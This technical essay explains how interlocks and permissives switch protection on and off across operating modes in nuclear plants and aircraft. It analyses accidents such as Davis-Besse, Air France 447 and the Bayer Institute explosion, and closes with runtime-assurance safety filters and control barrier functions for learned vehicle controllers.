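Operators begin a start-up from cold by heating and pressurising the coolant. When the pressure rises above 1915 psig, the logic restores the low-pressure trigger for injection. When the temperature rises above 553 °F, it restores the high-steam-flow trigger, which started the pumps needlessly at Salem.

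The operators then withdraw control rods, and the neutron count rises. Once an intermediate-range channel passes 10⁻¹⁰ amperes, they can block the source-range trip. If they don't, the reactor trips when the count reaches 100,000 a second. The block also cuts the high voltage to the source-range detectors, because the much stronger neutron flux at power could otherwise damage them.

When power reaches 10%, the operators may block the two trips set at 25%, and they must do so before power reaches that level. The logic automatically restores the at-power trips at 10%, then adds the single-loop flow trip at 39% and, at plants with P-9, the turbine-related trip at 50%. The trips at 109% power and at a pressuriser pressure of 2385 psig are among the trips that stay on throughout, because no permissive can block them.

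During a shutdown, the changes happen in reverse. Below 50% power, the reactor no longer has to trip when the turbine stops, because the steam dump system can remove the excess heat. Near 10%, the logic restores the two 25% trips and blocks the at-power group. The source-range trip returns when both intermediate-range channels fall below 10⁻¹⁰ amperes. As the operators cool and depressurise the plant, they block the two injection signals by hand.

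The logic blocks the at-power trips automatically, but an operator has to block the start-up trips, probably because of the accidents the start-up trips guard against. If control rods withdraw by mistake, power rises past the P-6 and P-10 setpoints just as it does in a planned start-up, so an automatic block would remove the trips during the accident they are there to stop. Requiring an operator to act confirms that the rise in power is intended, which cannot be determined from the detectors. The at-power trips can be blocked automatically because a reactor that has fallen below 10% power no longer needs them, whatever caused the fall.

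### The block on low-pressure injection

When coolant pressure falls below 1915 psig, the P-11 interlock lets an operator block the low-pressure safety injection signal, but it does not block the signal automatically. Pressure falls when a pipe breaks as well as during a planned cooldown, so an automatic block would disable the signal in every loss-of-coolant accident before pressure reached the injection setpoint of 1807 psig.

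The logic depends on three yes-or-no conditions. P is true when at least two of the three channels are below 1915 psig. B is true when the operator has selected the block. L is true when at least two channels have fallen to 1807 psig. The low-pressure injection signal is L AND NOT (P AND B).

| P: below 1915 psig | B: block selected | L: at or below 1807 psig | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Function active, no injection |
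| No | Yes | No | Block has no effect, function active |
| Yes | No | No | Function active, operator may block it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Function blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Injection starts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Function blocked, no injection from this signal |
| No | No | Yes | Impossible with working bistables; the formula gives injection |
| No | Yes | Yes | Impossible with working bistables; the formula gives injection |

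The last two rows could arise only from a fault, such as a bistable with the wrong setpoint, because a channel below 1807 psig is also below 1915 psig. The table assumes that the operator selects the block before the pressure falls to 1807 psig. Once injection has started, the memory circuit keeps the signal on, so a late block does not stop the pumps.

The operator has 108 psi in which to block the signal. A controlled cooldown that lowers the pressure by 20 psi a minute gives about five minutes. A large leak that lowers it by 20 psi a second gives about five seconds, so a mistaken block is unlikely. But a small leak that lowers it by 1 psi a second gives almost two minutes. If the crew mistook the leak for part of a planned cooldown, P-11 would allow them to block the signal. The high containment pressure signal, which they cannot block, would remain available.

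Later designs extend this method. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a newer Westinghouse reactor in which P-11 lets operators block injection signals triggered by low pressuriser pressure, low steam line pressure and low coolant inlet temperature. The logic unblocks all three automatically.

### Voting, hysteresis and indication

A permissive can fail by allowing a protective function to be blocked while the plant still needs it, or by not restoring the function after a block. Redundant channels and voting reduce both kinds of failure, as they do in the protective functions themselves.

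The table's two conditions for P-10, two channels above 10% to block and three below it to restore, describe a single vote. "At least two of four channels are above 10%" becomes false exactly when at least three are below. Restoration is therefore a 3oo4 vote, which still works if one channel sticks at a high reading. For P-11, restoration is a 2oo3 vote, which also tolerates one stuck channel.

P-6 is weaker in this respect, because both intermediate-range channels must be low before the source-range trip returns. If one channel sticks high, the trip stays off after a shutdown. Operators can switch the source-range detectors back on by hand, unless power is above 10%, when P-10 blocks this to protect the detectors. With P-7, a high turbine reading alone restores the at-power trips, so a single fault there is more likely to cause an unneeded trip than to leave protection off.

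Voting cannot make the permissive independent of the function when both use the same sensors. P-11 and low-pressure injection both depend on pressuriser pressure. If two of the three transmitters stuck at 2000 psig, they would outvote the third in both the permissive and the function. The logic would correctly keep the function unblocked in a hot plant, but the function could not detect a leak.

Faults can also occur in the permissive logic after the sensors. NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2011) describes how the US-APWR, a Mitsubishi reactor, handles such faults. Each of its four protection trains generates the interlock signals separately, and the next stage of logic takes a two-out-of-four (2oo4) vote on them, so a wrong permissive from one train has no effect on its own.

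If the pressure fluctuated by 5 psi around a permissive setpoint of 1915 psig, the logic would repeatedly remove the operators' block, and they would have to select it again each time. Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold to turn a condition on and another to turn it off. For example, P-11 might permit the block below 1915 psig but remove it only above 1925 psig. The drawback is that protection may stay off between the two thresholds, after the plant has left the region where blocking was first allowed. The safety analysis has to assume that protection returns only at the far edge of this band, so designers keep the band narrow. NRC's manual gives a single figure of 1915 psig for both directions.

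The operators also need to know which protection is active. According to the NRC, the solid-state version of the Westinghouse system drives about 200 status lamps and 100 alarm windows on the control board. The permissive panel includes lights that show when the neutron trips are blocked. A light for the permissive alone would not show this, because it would be on whether or not the operators had used the switches to block them. The signals to the lamps pass through optical isolation, so a short circuit in the display cannot disable the protection logic.

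Each protection train also has its own block switch for the intermediate-range trip. An operator who blocks only train A leaves train B able to trip the reactor, so an incomplete block is a likely cause of an unneeded trip, but not of lost protection.

### The mode switch in a boiling water reactor

Boiling water reactors have an operating mode switch with positions for shutdown, refuelling, start-up and run. An operator turns it by hand, and its position determines which protection functions are active. The Texas design uses such a switch alongside permissives that come from measurements.

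In run, the logic bypasses the trip from the neutron monitors used for start-up. The trip from the average power monitors stays active in every position. The switch also changes the voting. In shutdown, refuelling and start-up, one neutron channel can trip the reactor by itself, unless the operators disable this feature with a key. In run, the reactor trips only when at least two of the four divisions signal a trip. An unneeded trip does little harm when the reactor is producing no electricity, which is probably why the designers accept a more sensitive vote in those modes.

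The same plant bypasses its turbine-related trips when the measured steam pressure at the turbine's first stage, which rises with turbine load, is below a setpoint. At Peach Bottom, an older boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, the rod block monitor stops operators from withdrawing a control rod too far. According to *Control Rod Block Instrumentation*, the logic bypasses this monitor when average power is below a setpoint or when the operator selects a rod at the edge of the core.

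A mode switch improves on separate permissives by recording what the operators intend to do, which measurements cannot show, and by changing a whole group of functions together. But it stays where the operator left it when plant conditions change. If the crew raises power with the switch still in start-up, the sensitive low-power trips remain on and shut the reactor down. If they select run too early, they disable the start-up trip while the reactor may still need it.

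Boiling water reactors therefore check the switch position against steam pressure. In run, low steam pressure closes the main steam isolation valves, and their closure trips the reactor. An operator who selects run before the plant has enough steam pressure gets a shutdown instead of an unprotected start-up. The hand-operated switch is acceptable largely because measured limits like this one respond when its position does not match the plant's condition.

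### Mode tables in technical specifications

Interlocks determine when the logic can switch protection off, but a plant's technical specifications set out when staff must keep each function working. NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, which it updates periodically, list the modes in which each function is mandatory. The rows below follow the standard pattern for modes 1 (power operation) to 4 (hot shutdown).

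| Function | Modes in which it must work |
|---|---|
| Injection on low pressuriser pressure | 1 and 2; 3 above the P-11 setpoint |
| Injection on high containment pressure | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Manual start of injection | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Low power-range trip (25%) | 1 below P-10; 2 |
| Trip on low pressuriser pressure | 1 above P-7 |

The table must refer to permissives because a plant in mode 3 may be above or below 1915 psig. If the table simply required low-pressure injection in mode 3, operators could not use the block they need for a cooldown, but leaving out mode 3 would allow a plant at full pressure to run without the function.

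In mode 4, the specifications require no automatic injection signal based on pressure, but the operators must still be able to start the pumps by hand. The specifications rely on operators in this mode because the plant is cooler and produces less decay heat, which gives them more time to recognise a leak.

The operating rules also cover the circuits that remove bypasses. For Combustion Engineering plants, NRC includes the automatic removal feature in the same specification as the trips. A plant does not meet the specification if the circuit that should restore a bypassed trip has failed, even if the trip itself works during a test.

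### Why restoring protection is easier than removing it

In all these designs, a protective function can be off only while a measured condition or a selected mode allows it. Where an accident could produce the same measurement, an operator must also act. Restoring the function requires no permission and, in designs that follow IEEE 603, no operator. The rules for turning protection off are stricter because a failure to restore it has no effect until there is a demand. Restoring it too early would probably cause an unneeded actuation, which everyone notices. A forgotten bypass is therefore like a hidden dangerous failure, except that it disables every channel at once.

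The variable overpower trip at Combustion Engineering plants applies the same principle to a setpoint. NRC explains that the trip level is set about 10 percentage points above current power, between a minimum of about 30% and a maximum of 106.5%. It falls automatically with power but rises only when an operator presses a button. At 20% power, for example, the trip level is 30%. If power rises, an alarm sounds at 26%, and the reactor shuts down at 30% unless the operator resets the trip level first. The crew repeats this reset several times on the way to full power. An unintended rise in power therefore ends in a trip, as it does with the block switches at a Westinghouse plant.

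Automatic restoration is practical only if the protective function does not act as soon as it is restored. In the Westinghouse plant, interlocks restore the low-pressure injection signal at 108 psi above its actuation setpoint, and they restore the trips set at 25% power at 10%. These gaps let a plant change modes without an unneeded actuation. They are part of the interlock design, and changing either the restoration setpoint or the actuation setpoint changes the gap.

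The asymmetry does not hold for overpressure protection in a cold vessel. Years of neutron irradiation make vessel steel more brittle, so a pressure that is harmless at operating temperature could crack the steel when it is cold. Westinghouse plants and some Combustion Engineering plants also become water-solid during shutdown, according to the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*. Without a steam cushion, starting a pump or heating the water can raise the pressure quickly.

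These plants therefore use two power-operated relief valves with a second, much lower opening pressure, typically a few hundred psi, that applies only when the coolant is cold. Some plants arm this protection automatically using temperature signals, while others rely on an operator to turn a switch, with an alarm as a reminder. Plants by a third maker, Babcock & Wilcox, keep steam or nitrogen in the pressuriser during shutdown. The gas slows any rise in pressure so that operators have time to stop it, with a single relief valve as a backup if they do not.

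If the low setpoint became active at full power, the valves would open immediately, because normal pressure is several times higher, and cause a small loss-of-coolant accident. Failing to arm this protection in a cold plant is also dangerous, so no default is safe in both conditions. The temperature measurement therefore has to be reliable, since an error in either direction could be dangerous. The NRC requires the cold overpressure system to withstand a single failure, to be testable and to work on emergency power.

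Other equipment is also necessary in one operating mode and hazardous in another. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes interlocks that keep the accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure, available for injection above certain coolant pressures. Another interlock protects the residual heat removal system, which the operators must connect once the plant has cooled, from the high pressure of a hot plant. In a cold Westinghouse plant, the standard specifications require the operators to isolate the accumulators and limit the number of pumps that can inject. Otherwise, if several pumps started when they weren't needed, they could raise the pressure faster than the relief valves could lower it.

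## Failures of mode-dependent protection

An interlock that depends on the operating mode can fail in three ways. It can leave a protective function active in a mode where the function's action does harm. It can withhold the function because the measurements indicate the wrong mode. Or people can bypass the function for a practical reason and keep bypassing it when the reason no longer applies. Investigators have documented all three failures, and in most of their cases the logic worked as its designers intended.

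### Protection left active where it does harm

On 19 April 1980 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was shut down for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-20* (1980), the coolant was at about 90 °F (32 °C), the bolts on the vessel head were slack, and the access covers on top of the steam generators were off. One loop of the residual heat removal system was cooling the fuel. The other loop and one emergency diesel generator were out of service for maintenance.

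The plant's emergency logic had four channels with two-out-of-four voting and five levels of response, the fifth of which was recirculation. After a pipe break, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, while water spilling from the break collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment. The pumps have to switch to the sump before the tank runs dry. According to NRC's *Issue 24*, fully or partly automating the switch reduces the risk of human error but slightly increases the risk of an inadvertent actuation. Switching too early is dangerous because the sump may not yet hold enough water for the pumps.

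The logic had no signal to indicate refuelling, so it treated a low tank level as a sign that an accident had already filled the sump. The staff had disconnected the high-pressure injection and containment spray pumps so that a false signal could not start them, but left the recirculation function enabled while the sump was dry.

At 2:00 p.m. a short circuit opened a breaker in a non-safety power supply. Because of the maintenance work, channels 1 and 3 were drawing power through that breaker. A channel without power counted as a vote for action, so losing these two produced enough votes to trigger all five levels. The valves from the sump opened and the valves from the tank closed. While the valves moved, water ran from the tank into the sump by gravity. Two minutes later an operator stopped the only working cooling pump to avoid spilling coolant through the openings in the circuit.

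The operators restored power to the two channels at 2:33 and tried the pump again at 2:44, but found air in its suction line and stopped it to prevent damage. They had to vent the system before restarting the flow at 4:25. By then a protective action had left the fuel without cooling for almost two and a half hours, and the coolant had reached 170 °F (77 °C), still well below boiling.

NRC identified three contributing factors, and correcting any one of them could have prevented the event. The procedures did not require staff to block recirculation, maintenance had put two channels on one supply and removed the spare cooling loop, and the 2oo4 voting was vulnerable because any of six pairs of channels could complete the vote. NRC pointed out that a vote requiring one odd-numbered and one even-numbered channel would have ignored the loss of channels 1 and 3. Such a vote still leaves four pairs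 that can cause a spurious actuation and, unlike a 2oo4 vote, can miss a demand if both odd or both even channels fail.

The simpler fix was to block the function in the mode where it had no use, which the plant did by closing the sump valves and disconnecting their power. In *Bulletin 80-12* (1980), the NRC told all operators of pressurised water reactors to review their plants, and suggested that they disable automatic recirculation before cold shutdown or refuelling. It also asked them to amend their technical specifications on decay heat removal. A similar event at Davis-Besse later that year drained about 15,000 gallons from the tank to the sump in the minute and a half that the valves took to move.

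Another protective function interrupted shutdown cooling at many more plants. The residual heat removal pumps draw water from the cooling circuit through two motor-operated valves in series. The pipes beyond the valves can withstand only low pressure and run outside the containment, so full operating pressure could burst them and release coolant there. According to NRC's *Issue 96*, risk studies of the Indian Point 2 and Zion plants found that these valves were the most likely route for such an accident.

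In the 1960s, designers kept the residual heat removal valves shut while the reactor was at power by putting an interlock on one valve and disconnecting the other from its electricity supply. Burns, Gerlowski and Malinchak (1987), in *Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock Removal Report*, report that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began asking for automatic closure as well in 1971. At Diablo Canyon in California, the valves could not be opened above about 390 psig, and open valves closed automatically at about 700 psig.

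In the Westinghouse design, according to NRC's *Issue 99*, each valve's automatic closure depended on a single pressure channel, whose relays closed the valve when they lost power. Losing one instrument power supply therefore closed one valve, which was enough to stop the flow. Of 27 automatic closures up to 1981, only two followed a real rise in pressure. The other 25 occurred over 206 reactor-years, a rate of 0.12 per plant per year. By 1983, automatic closure accounted for 37 of the 130 recorded losses of shutdown cooling at American pressurised water reactors.

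A closed suction valve can stop the cooling and damage the running pump. It also cuts off both the relief valves on the suction pipe and the line operators use to let water out of the circuit. In a water-solid plant, the pressure can then rise quickly, so an interlock intended to protect pipes from high pressure could cause high pressure in the reactor vessel.

The interlock was also too slow to stop most pressure surges. Its valves took about two minutes to close, whereas starting an idle coolant pump could raise the pressure by roughly 1,500 psi in 90 seconds if no relief valve opened. The relief valves protected the pipes during shutdown. Automatic closure was useful against one mistake, in which operators closed one of the two valves before a start-up, forgot the other and raised the pressure. If they forgot both, the relief valves would keep the pressure down and they would notice the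 mistake.

The case for removing automatic closure rested on comparing two risks, a leak outside the containment at power and a loss of cooling during shutdown. Burns and colleagues calculated both risks for Diablo Canyon, with automatic closure and with an alarm in its place. The alarm would sound if either valve was not fully closed when the pressure was high.

| Diablo Canyon | With automatic closure | With an alarm instead |
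|---|---|---|
| Leak into the low-pressure pipes at power, per year | 6.17 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.76 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of that leak rate due to a valve left open | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| Leak caused by a pressure surge in a cold plant, per year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Chance of a needless valve closure in six weeks of cooling | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Most of the leak rate at power comes from both valves rupturing one after the other, which neither an interlock nor an alarm can prevent. The small drop in the leak rate comes from the alarm, so the figures do not show that removing the interlock alone would be safe. Removal makes leaks during cold pressure surges about 350 times more likely, but they remain extremely rare. For another plant, Northeast Utilities' *SDC Auto-Closure Interlock Removal at Millstone Unit 2* (1991) instead found a very slight increase in the overall leak rate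 and judged it insignificant.

The benefit was probably larger than the table shows. The model predicts about one needless closure in a thousand six-week periods, but plants had experienced 0.12 a year. Most of these closures came from human errors, often during testing and maintenance, which a model built largely from component failure rates would tend to leave out.

NRC roughly estimated the harm itself by multiplying the 0.12 closures a year by a 4% chance that operators could not reopen the valve in time, a 10% chance that the steam generators were unavailable and a 1% chance that the charging pumps were also unavailable. The result was 4.8 core melts per million reactor-years, about eight times the whole leak rate at Diablo Canyon. The comparison mixes different plants, and a leak outside the containment would release more radioactive material than most core melts inside it. NRC also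 thought its 4% was too high and its figures for the backup equipment might be too low. But Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, reached the same conclusion in a study of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which found that the combined risk was lowest with no automatic closure.

The NRC first considered keeping the interlock and requiring two channels to agree before a valve closed (2oo2 voting). It estimated that this would have cut needless closures from 0.12 to 0.018 a year, but admitted that the estimate ignored the greater chance of a valve failing to close when needed.

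In the end the agency recommended removing the automatic closure but did not require it. Thadani (1989), in *Acceptance for Referencing WCAP-11736 Rev. 0.0, Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock*, accepted the analysis by Westinghouse plant owners on five conditions. Each valve needed an alarm, and its position signal had to work when the valve motor was disconnected. Plants had to revise their procedures and, where feasible, cut power to the valves before testing them for leaks. The valve motors had to be too weak to open the valves against full pressure. The interlock against opening stayed in place, and each plant still had to apply separately. Many plants applied and removed the automatic closure.

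By then the NRC had become more worried about losing cooling during shutdown. Its *Loss of Decay Heat Removal* (1988) warned that severe core damage could follow in about an hour, whereas people had previously regarded four hours as a cautious estimate. Some plants kept automatic closure, however. *All Other Instrumentation Systems Required for Safety*, a chapter of the safety report for the Susquehanna boiling water reactors in Pennsylvania, describes similar valves that still close automatically on high pressure, with no bypass. The studies that favoured removing automatic closure covered pressurised water reactors, and even for those the NRC insisted on checking each plant.

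### Protection withheld because of a misread mode

Some devices that help an airliner stop on a runway are dangerous in the air. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift, putting the aircraft's weight on the wheels so the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forward. In 1991 a reverser deployed during the climb of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Aircraft therefore need an interlock that allows these devices to operate only after landing.

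On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, the thrust reversers could deploy only when both main landing gear legs carried enough weight to compress them, about 6.3 tonnes each. The ground spoilers could deploy under the same condition or when the main wheels were spinning at 72 knots or more. Both conditions are good signs of an ordinary landing.

Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain, with 70 people on board. The crew had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so they flew about 20 knots faster than usual and kept one wing low against an expected crosswind. But the wind had shifted and was partly behind them. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later at 1,525 metres. Until then the left leg carried no weight and the wheels were sliding on a film of water instead of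 spinning up, so neither condition held. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only after the left leg touched down, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at about 72 knots, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died.

The sensors had measured the state of the landing gear correctly. The logic blocked braking because the designers had not allowed for an aircraft rolling fast on one leg over a flooded runway. Poland's accident commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and listed the limits on braking as a contributing factor. Airbus later reduced the weight required on each leg to about two tonnes. This makes a gentle touchdown easier to detect, but a leg still in the air would not meet the lower threshold either.

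The McDonnell Douglas MD-82 had a take-off warning that was active on the ground and blocked in flight, where it would have been a nuisance. It sounded if the pilots advanced the throttles without setting the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that let a wing produce enough lift at low speed. A relay that followed the position of the landing gear switched the warning between the two states.

Before Spanair Flight 5022 left Madrid on 20 August 2008, the crew noticed that an outside temperature probe was overheating on the ground, although its heater was supposed to work only in flight. They returned to the stand, and maintenance staff disconnected the heater. On the second attempt, the pilots did not set the flaps and slats and missed the omission in their checks. The takeoff configuration warning did not sound. The aircraft lifted off, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 154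 of the 172 people on board.

The relay that controlled the probe heater also controlled the warning. A relay stuck in its in-flight position would explain both the hot probe and the missing alarm. Spain's accident commission considered this in its 2011 report but could not establish why the warning had failed. The technicians treated the hot probe as a heater fault, but if the relay was stuck, the hot probe was the only visible sign that part of the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

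In 1987, another MD-82 had crashed at Detroit after its crew took off without extending the flaps and no warning sounded. The manufacturer then recommended that airlines test the warning before every flight, but Spanair tested it less often. Within months of the Madrid accident, the European regulator required the test before every flight. The test doesn't prevent the relay from failing, but it limits an unnoticed failure to one flight, much as a proof test in a plant limits how long a hidden failure can last.

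In the third case, the withheld protection was a stall warning. The Airbus A330 sounded an alarm when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, indicating that the wing was close to stalling. The vanes that measure this angle need enough airflow to work, so the computers rejected their readings when measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, said this limit was partly meant to prevent spurious warnings.

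On 1 June 2009 ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the angle of attack became so extreme that the measured airspeed fell below the minimum at which the warning operates, and the warning stopped even though the stall had deepened. After that, the warning returned when the pilot lowered the nose, because the speed readings became valid again, and stopped when he raised it. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after the warning first stopped, killing all 228 people on board.

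In effect, the stall-warning logic treated the vanes as unreliable when the measured speed was below 60 knots, which is reasonable for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground. The BEA's 2012 report found that the crew never identified the stall. One possible reason it listed was that the crew could have taken brief stall warnings early in the event as spurious. The report recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work in flight at very low measured speeds.

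A weight-on-wheels signal could have distinguished a taxiing aircraft from a stalled one. But blocked probes can also give very low airspeed readings in normal flight, so a stall warning that stayed active below 60 knots would sometimes have sounded unnecessarily.

### A bypass used after its conditions had gone

At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, a vessel called the residue treater broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. When the vessel held enough solvent at the right temperature, the methomyl decomposed about as fast as it arrived. If the vessel was too cool, methomyl could accumulate and then decompose all at once, so an interlock blocked the methomyl feed until the contents reached a minimum temperature.

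The vessel's heater had trouble reaching that temperature, so the operators had long bypassed the interlock during start-up and added some methomyl early to let heat from the reaction finish warming the solvent. This had worked, but it relied on a vessel full of warm solvent and a modest amount of methomyl.

On 28 August 2008 the unit was starting up after a long shutdown, with a new control system that the operators were still learning. They bypassed the interlock as usual, but nobody had first filled the treater with solvent and heated it. The feed also contained far more methomyl than normal because of trouble earlier in the process. The methomyl accumulated and began to decompose, the pressure rose faster than the relief system could release it, and the vessel exploded, killing two workers.

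The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, blamed departures from the written start-up procedure, including the bypass. It also found poor training on the control system and an inadequate safety review before the restart. An adequate heater would have been the lasting remedy for the bypass. In March 2011 Bayer dropped plans to resume making methyl isocyanate, an ingredient of methomyl, at the site.

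Unlike an operating bypass at a reactor, the bypass at Institute had no permissive. If the control system had allowed the bypass only when the solvent was at its normal level and nearly hot enough, the operators could still have used it on ordinary days, but the system would have blocked it on 28 August.

### Why no single default works

The six cases differ in what determined the mode, what the people present could notice, and which way the protection should have defaulted when the mode was uncertain.

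| Case | What determined whether protection acted | What the crew could see | Safer default in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Four channels, two of them on one power supply | Loss of power and cooling, within minutes | Recirculation off |
| Suction valves | One pressure channel for each valve | Loss of flow, usually at once | Valves stay open during cooling |
| Lufthansa 2904 | Weight on both legs or wheel speed | Weak braking, with seconds to respond | Braking allowed |
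| Spanair 5022 | Probably one relay | Nothing, apart from the hot probe | Warning on |
| Air France 447 | Measured airspeed from three systems | A warning that stopped and returned | Warning on |
| Bayer, Institute | A bypass set by the operators | The bypass, which had become routine | Interlock on |

The outcome depended on a single component for each suction valve and probably at Madrid, as it did on one angle-of-attack sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS. A second channel could have helped in these cases. Davis-Besse nominally had four channels, but maintenance had made two of them depend on one breaker. More sensors would not have helped Flight 2904, whose instruments were correct, and would have helped Flight 447 very little, because the extreme angle of attack disturbed all the speed probes at once.

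The failures that operators could see did the least damage. NRC found that in the suction-valve events up to 1981, operators reopened the valves immediately in every case except Davis-Besse. A failed take-off warning, however, is silent, just as a working one is when the flaps are set correctly. The comparison does not prove that visibility limited the damage, because a reactor in shutdown also gives its operators much more time than an aircraft does.

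Leaving protection on whenever the mode is in doubt would have helped at Madrid, at Institute and on Flight 447, but it is how Davis-Besse lost its cooling. Switching protection off whenever the mode is in doubt would have helped at Davis-Besse but not in the other three cases. Holding the last confirmed mode would have kept the stall warning sounding on Flight 447, but at Warsaw the logic held the last confirmed mode, which was flight, for nine seconds too long.

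Leaving the decision to people works for the suction valves because an alarm during start-up gives the crew time to find the open valve. The pilots at Warsaw had no such time. The operators at Institute had the time and authority to decide, but they switched the interlock off.

The choice of default therefore has to depend on what each error would do in that mode, but sometimes a single default has to cover two modes that call for opposite ones. A thrust reverser that deployed in the air killed 223 people in 1991, while reversers that deployed late contributed to two deaths at Warsaw. Airbus kept the reversers locked by default and made them easier to unlock on landing.

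## How a safety filter decides to override a learned controller

The interlocks in reactors and airliners guard equipment whose behaviour engineers can describe in advance. The developers of a learned controller, such as a neural network trained to drive a vehicle, usually cannot work out what it will command in every situation. One answer is to leave the network unverified and add a safety layer, a monitor that can block, alter or replace its commands.

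*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, called runtime assurance. At short intervals, the learned controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. A safety filter checks the command and passes it on unchanged if the vehicle will remain safe. If the check fails, the filter either corrects the command or hands over to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The filter has to keep the vehicle within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, stay close to the proposed command.

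The safety argument then rests on the filter and the backup, so developers can retrain the network without verifying the filter again. A network that often operates close to a limit will still trigger the filter far more than a cautious one. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it.

A safety filter's unneeded interventions are harder to identify than unneeded reactor trips. Investigators can usually establish afterwards whether a reactor had a real leak. But when a filter brakes for an obstacle, engineers do not see whether the learned controller would have braked on its own. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), a paper on language models, counts an intervention as unnecessary if the output would have been safe without it. Engineers can apply the same test to a simulated vehicle by repeating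 the run with the filter off, but they cannot repeat a real drive as exactly.

### When a vehicle can still stop

A vehicle can satisfy every limit now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can continue to satisfy them.

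Designers describe the safe set with a function h of the state x, which they choose so that h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration they can achieve. The value of h is the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked fully now.

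A car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road can brake at 6 m/s² and stop in 33 m. The designer cannot be sure the road will be dry and so designs the filter for braking at 4 m/s², which requires 50 m. A delay of 0.2 s adds 4 m to both distances. On a dry road, the filter therefore takes over when the car is 54 m from the obstacle, although taking over at 37 m would still stop the car in time.

A car at constant speed covers the 17 m between those points in about 0.8 s. The intervention was unnecessary if the learned controller would have started braking in time during that interval. If the controller had missed the obstacle, the filter prevented a collision, though it acted earlier than necessary. On a wet road where the car can actually brake at only 4 m/s², 54 m is the last point at which the filter can act in time.

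The assumed braking works like a setpoint margin in a plant, except that this margin grows with the square of the speed, from about 4 m at 10 m/s to 38 m at 30 m/s. A cautious assumption that goes unnoticed in a car park can therefore cause frequent interventions on a motorway. Measuring road friction would let the filter use a different braking value in each condition, but measurement errors could make that value wrong.

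### From a safety condition to a command

The simplest filter is a switch. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, write it as

u_act = u_des if h(x′) ≥ 0, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the command the main controller proposes, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command that reaches the actuators. The filter predicts x′, the state one time step later if it accepts u_des. It has to check the predicted state because a car whose h has already fallen below zero may be unable to bring it back up.

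The switch needs very little computation, but engineers must first find h. Finding it is easy for a car on a straight road and very hard for an aircraft among several moving obstacles. Engineers who cannot find the exact safe set may use a smaller set that they can prove safe. The filter then intervenes in every state outside that smaller set, including those from which the vehicle could have recovered.

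Another method, model predictive shielding, replaces the formula with a simulation. At each update, the filter simulates the vehicle following the main controller for a short interval Δt and then the backup for a longer time T_B. It accepts the proposed command only if the simulated vehicle stays within every limit throughout Δt + T_B and ends in a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the simulation must end with the car stopped. If the command fails this check, the backup takes over at once. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and two related ones.

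A filter can also correct the command instead of replacing it. Let the vehicle's state change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion without control and g the effect of the command u. The filter then finds the u that makes

‖u − u_des‖² as small as possible, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term in the condition is the rate at which h changes. The second, α, increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at zero. If some available command always meets the condition, h is a control barrier function.

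For the car with 6 m/s² of braking and no delay, setting α(h) = kh means the condition requires a deceleration of at least 6(1 − kh/v) m/s². With k = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter begins to brake gently when h is 40 m and the car is 73 m from the obstacle. The required deceleration is 3 m/s² at 53 m and the full 6 m/s² at 33 m.

Suppose the learned controller would coast until 50 m and then brake at 5 m/s². It would stop with 10 m to spare, yet the filter starts braking 23 m before the controller would. With k = 2 per second, the filter would never intervene, because it would not act until 43 m, and by then the controller is already braking hard enough. But the higher value leaves less room for error. If the controller failed to brake, the required deceleration would rise from zero to the full 6 m/s² in half a second.

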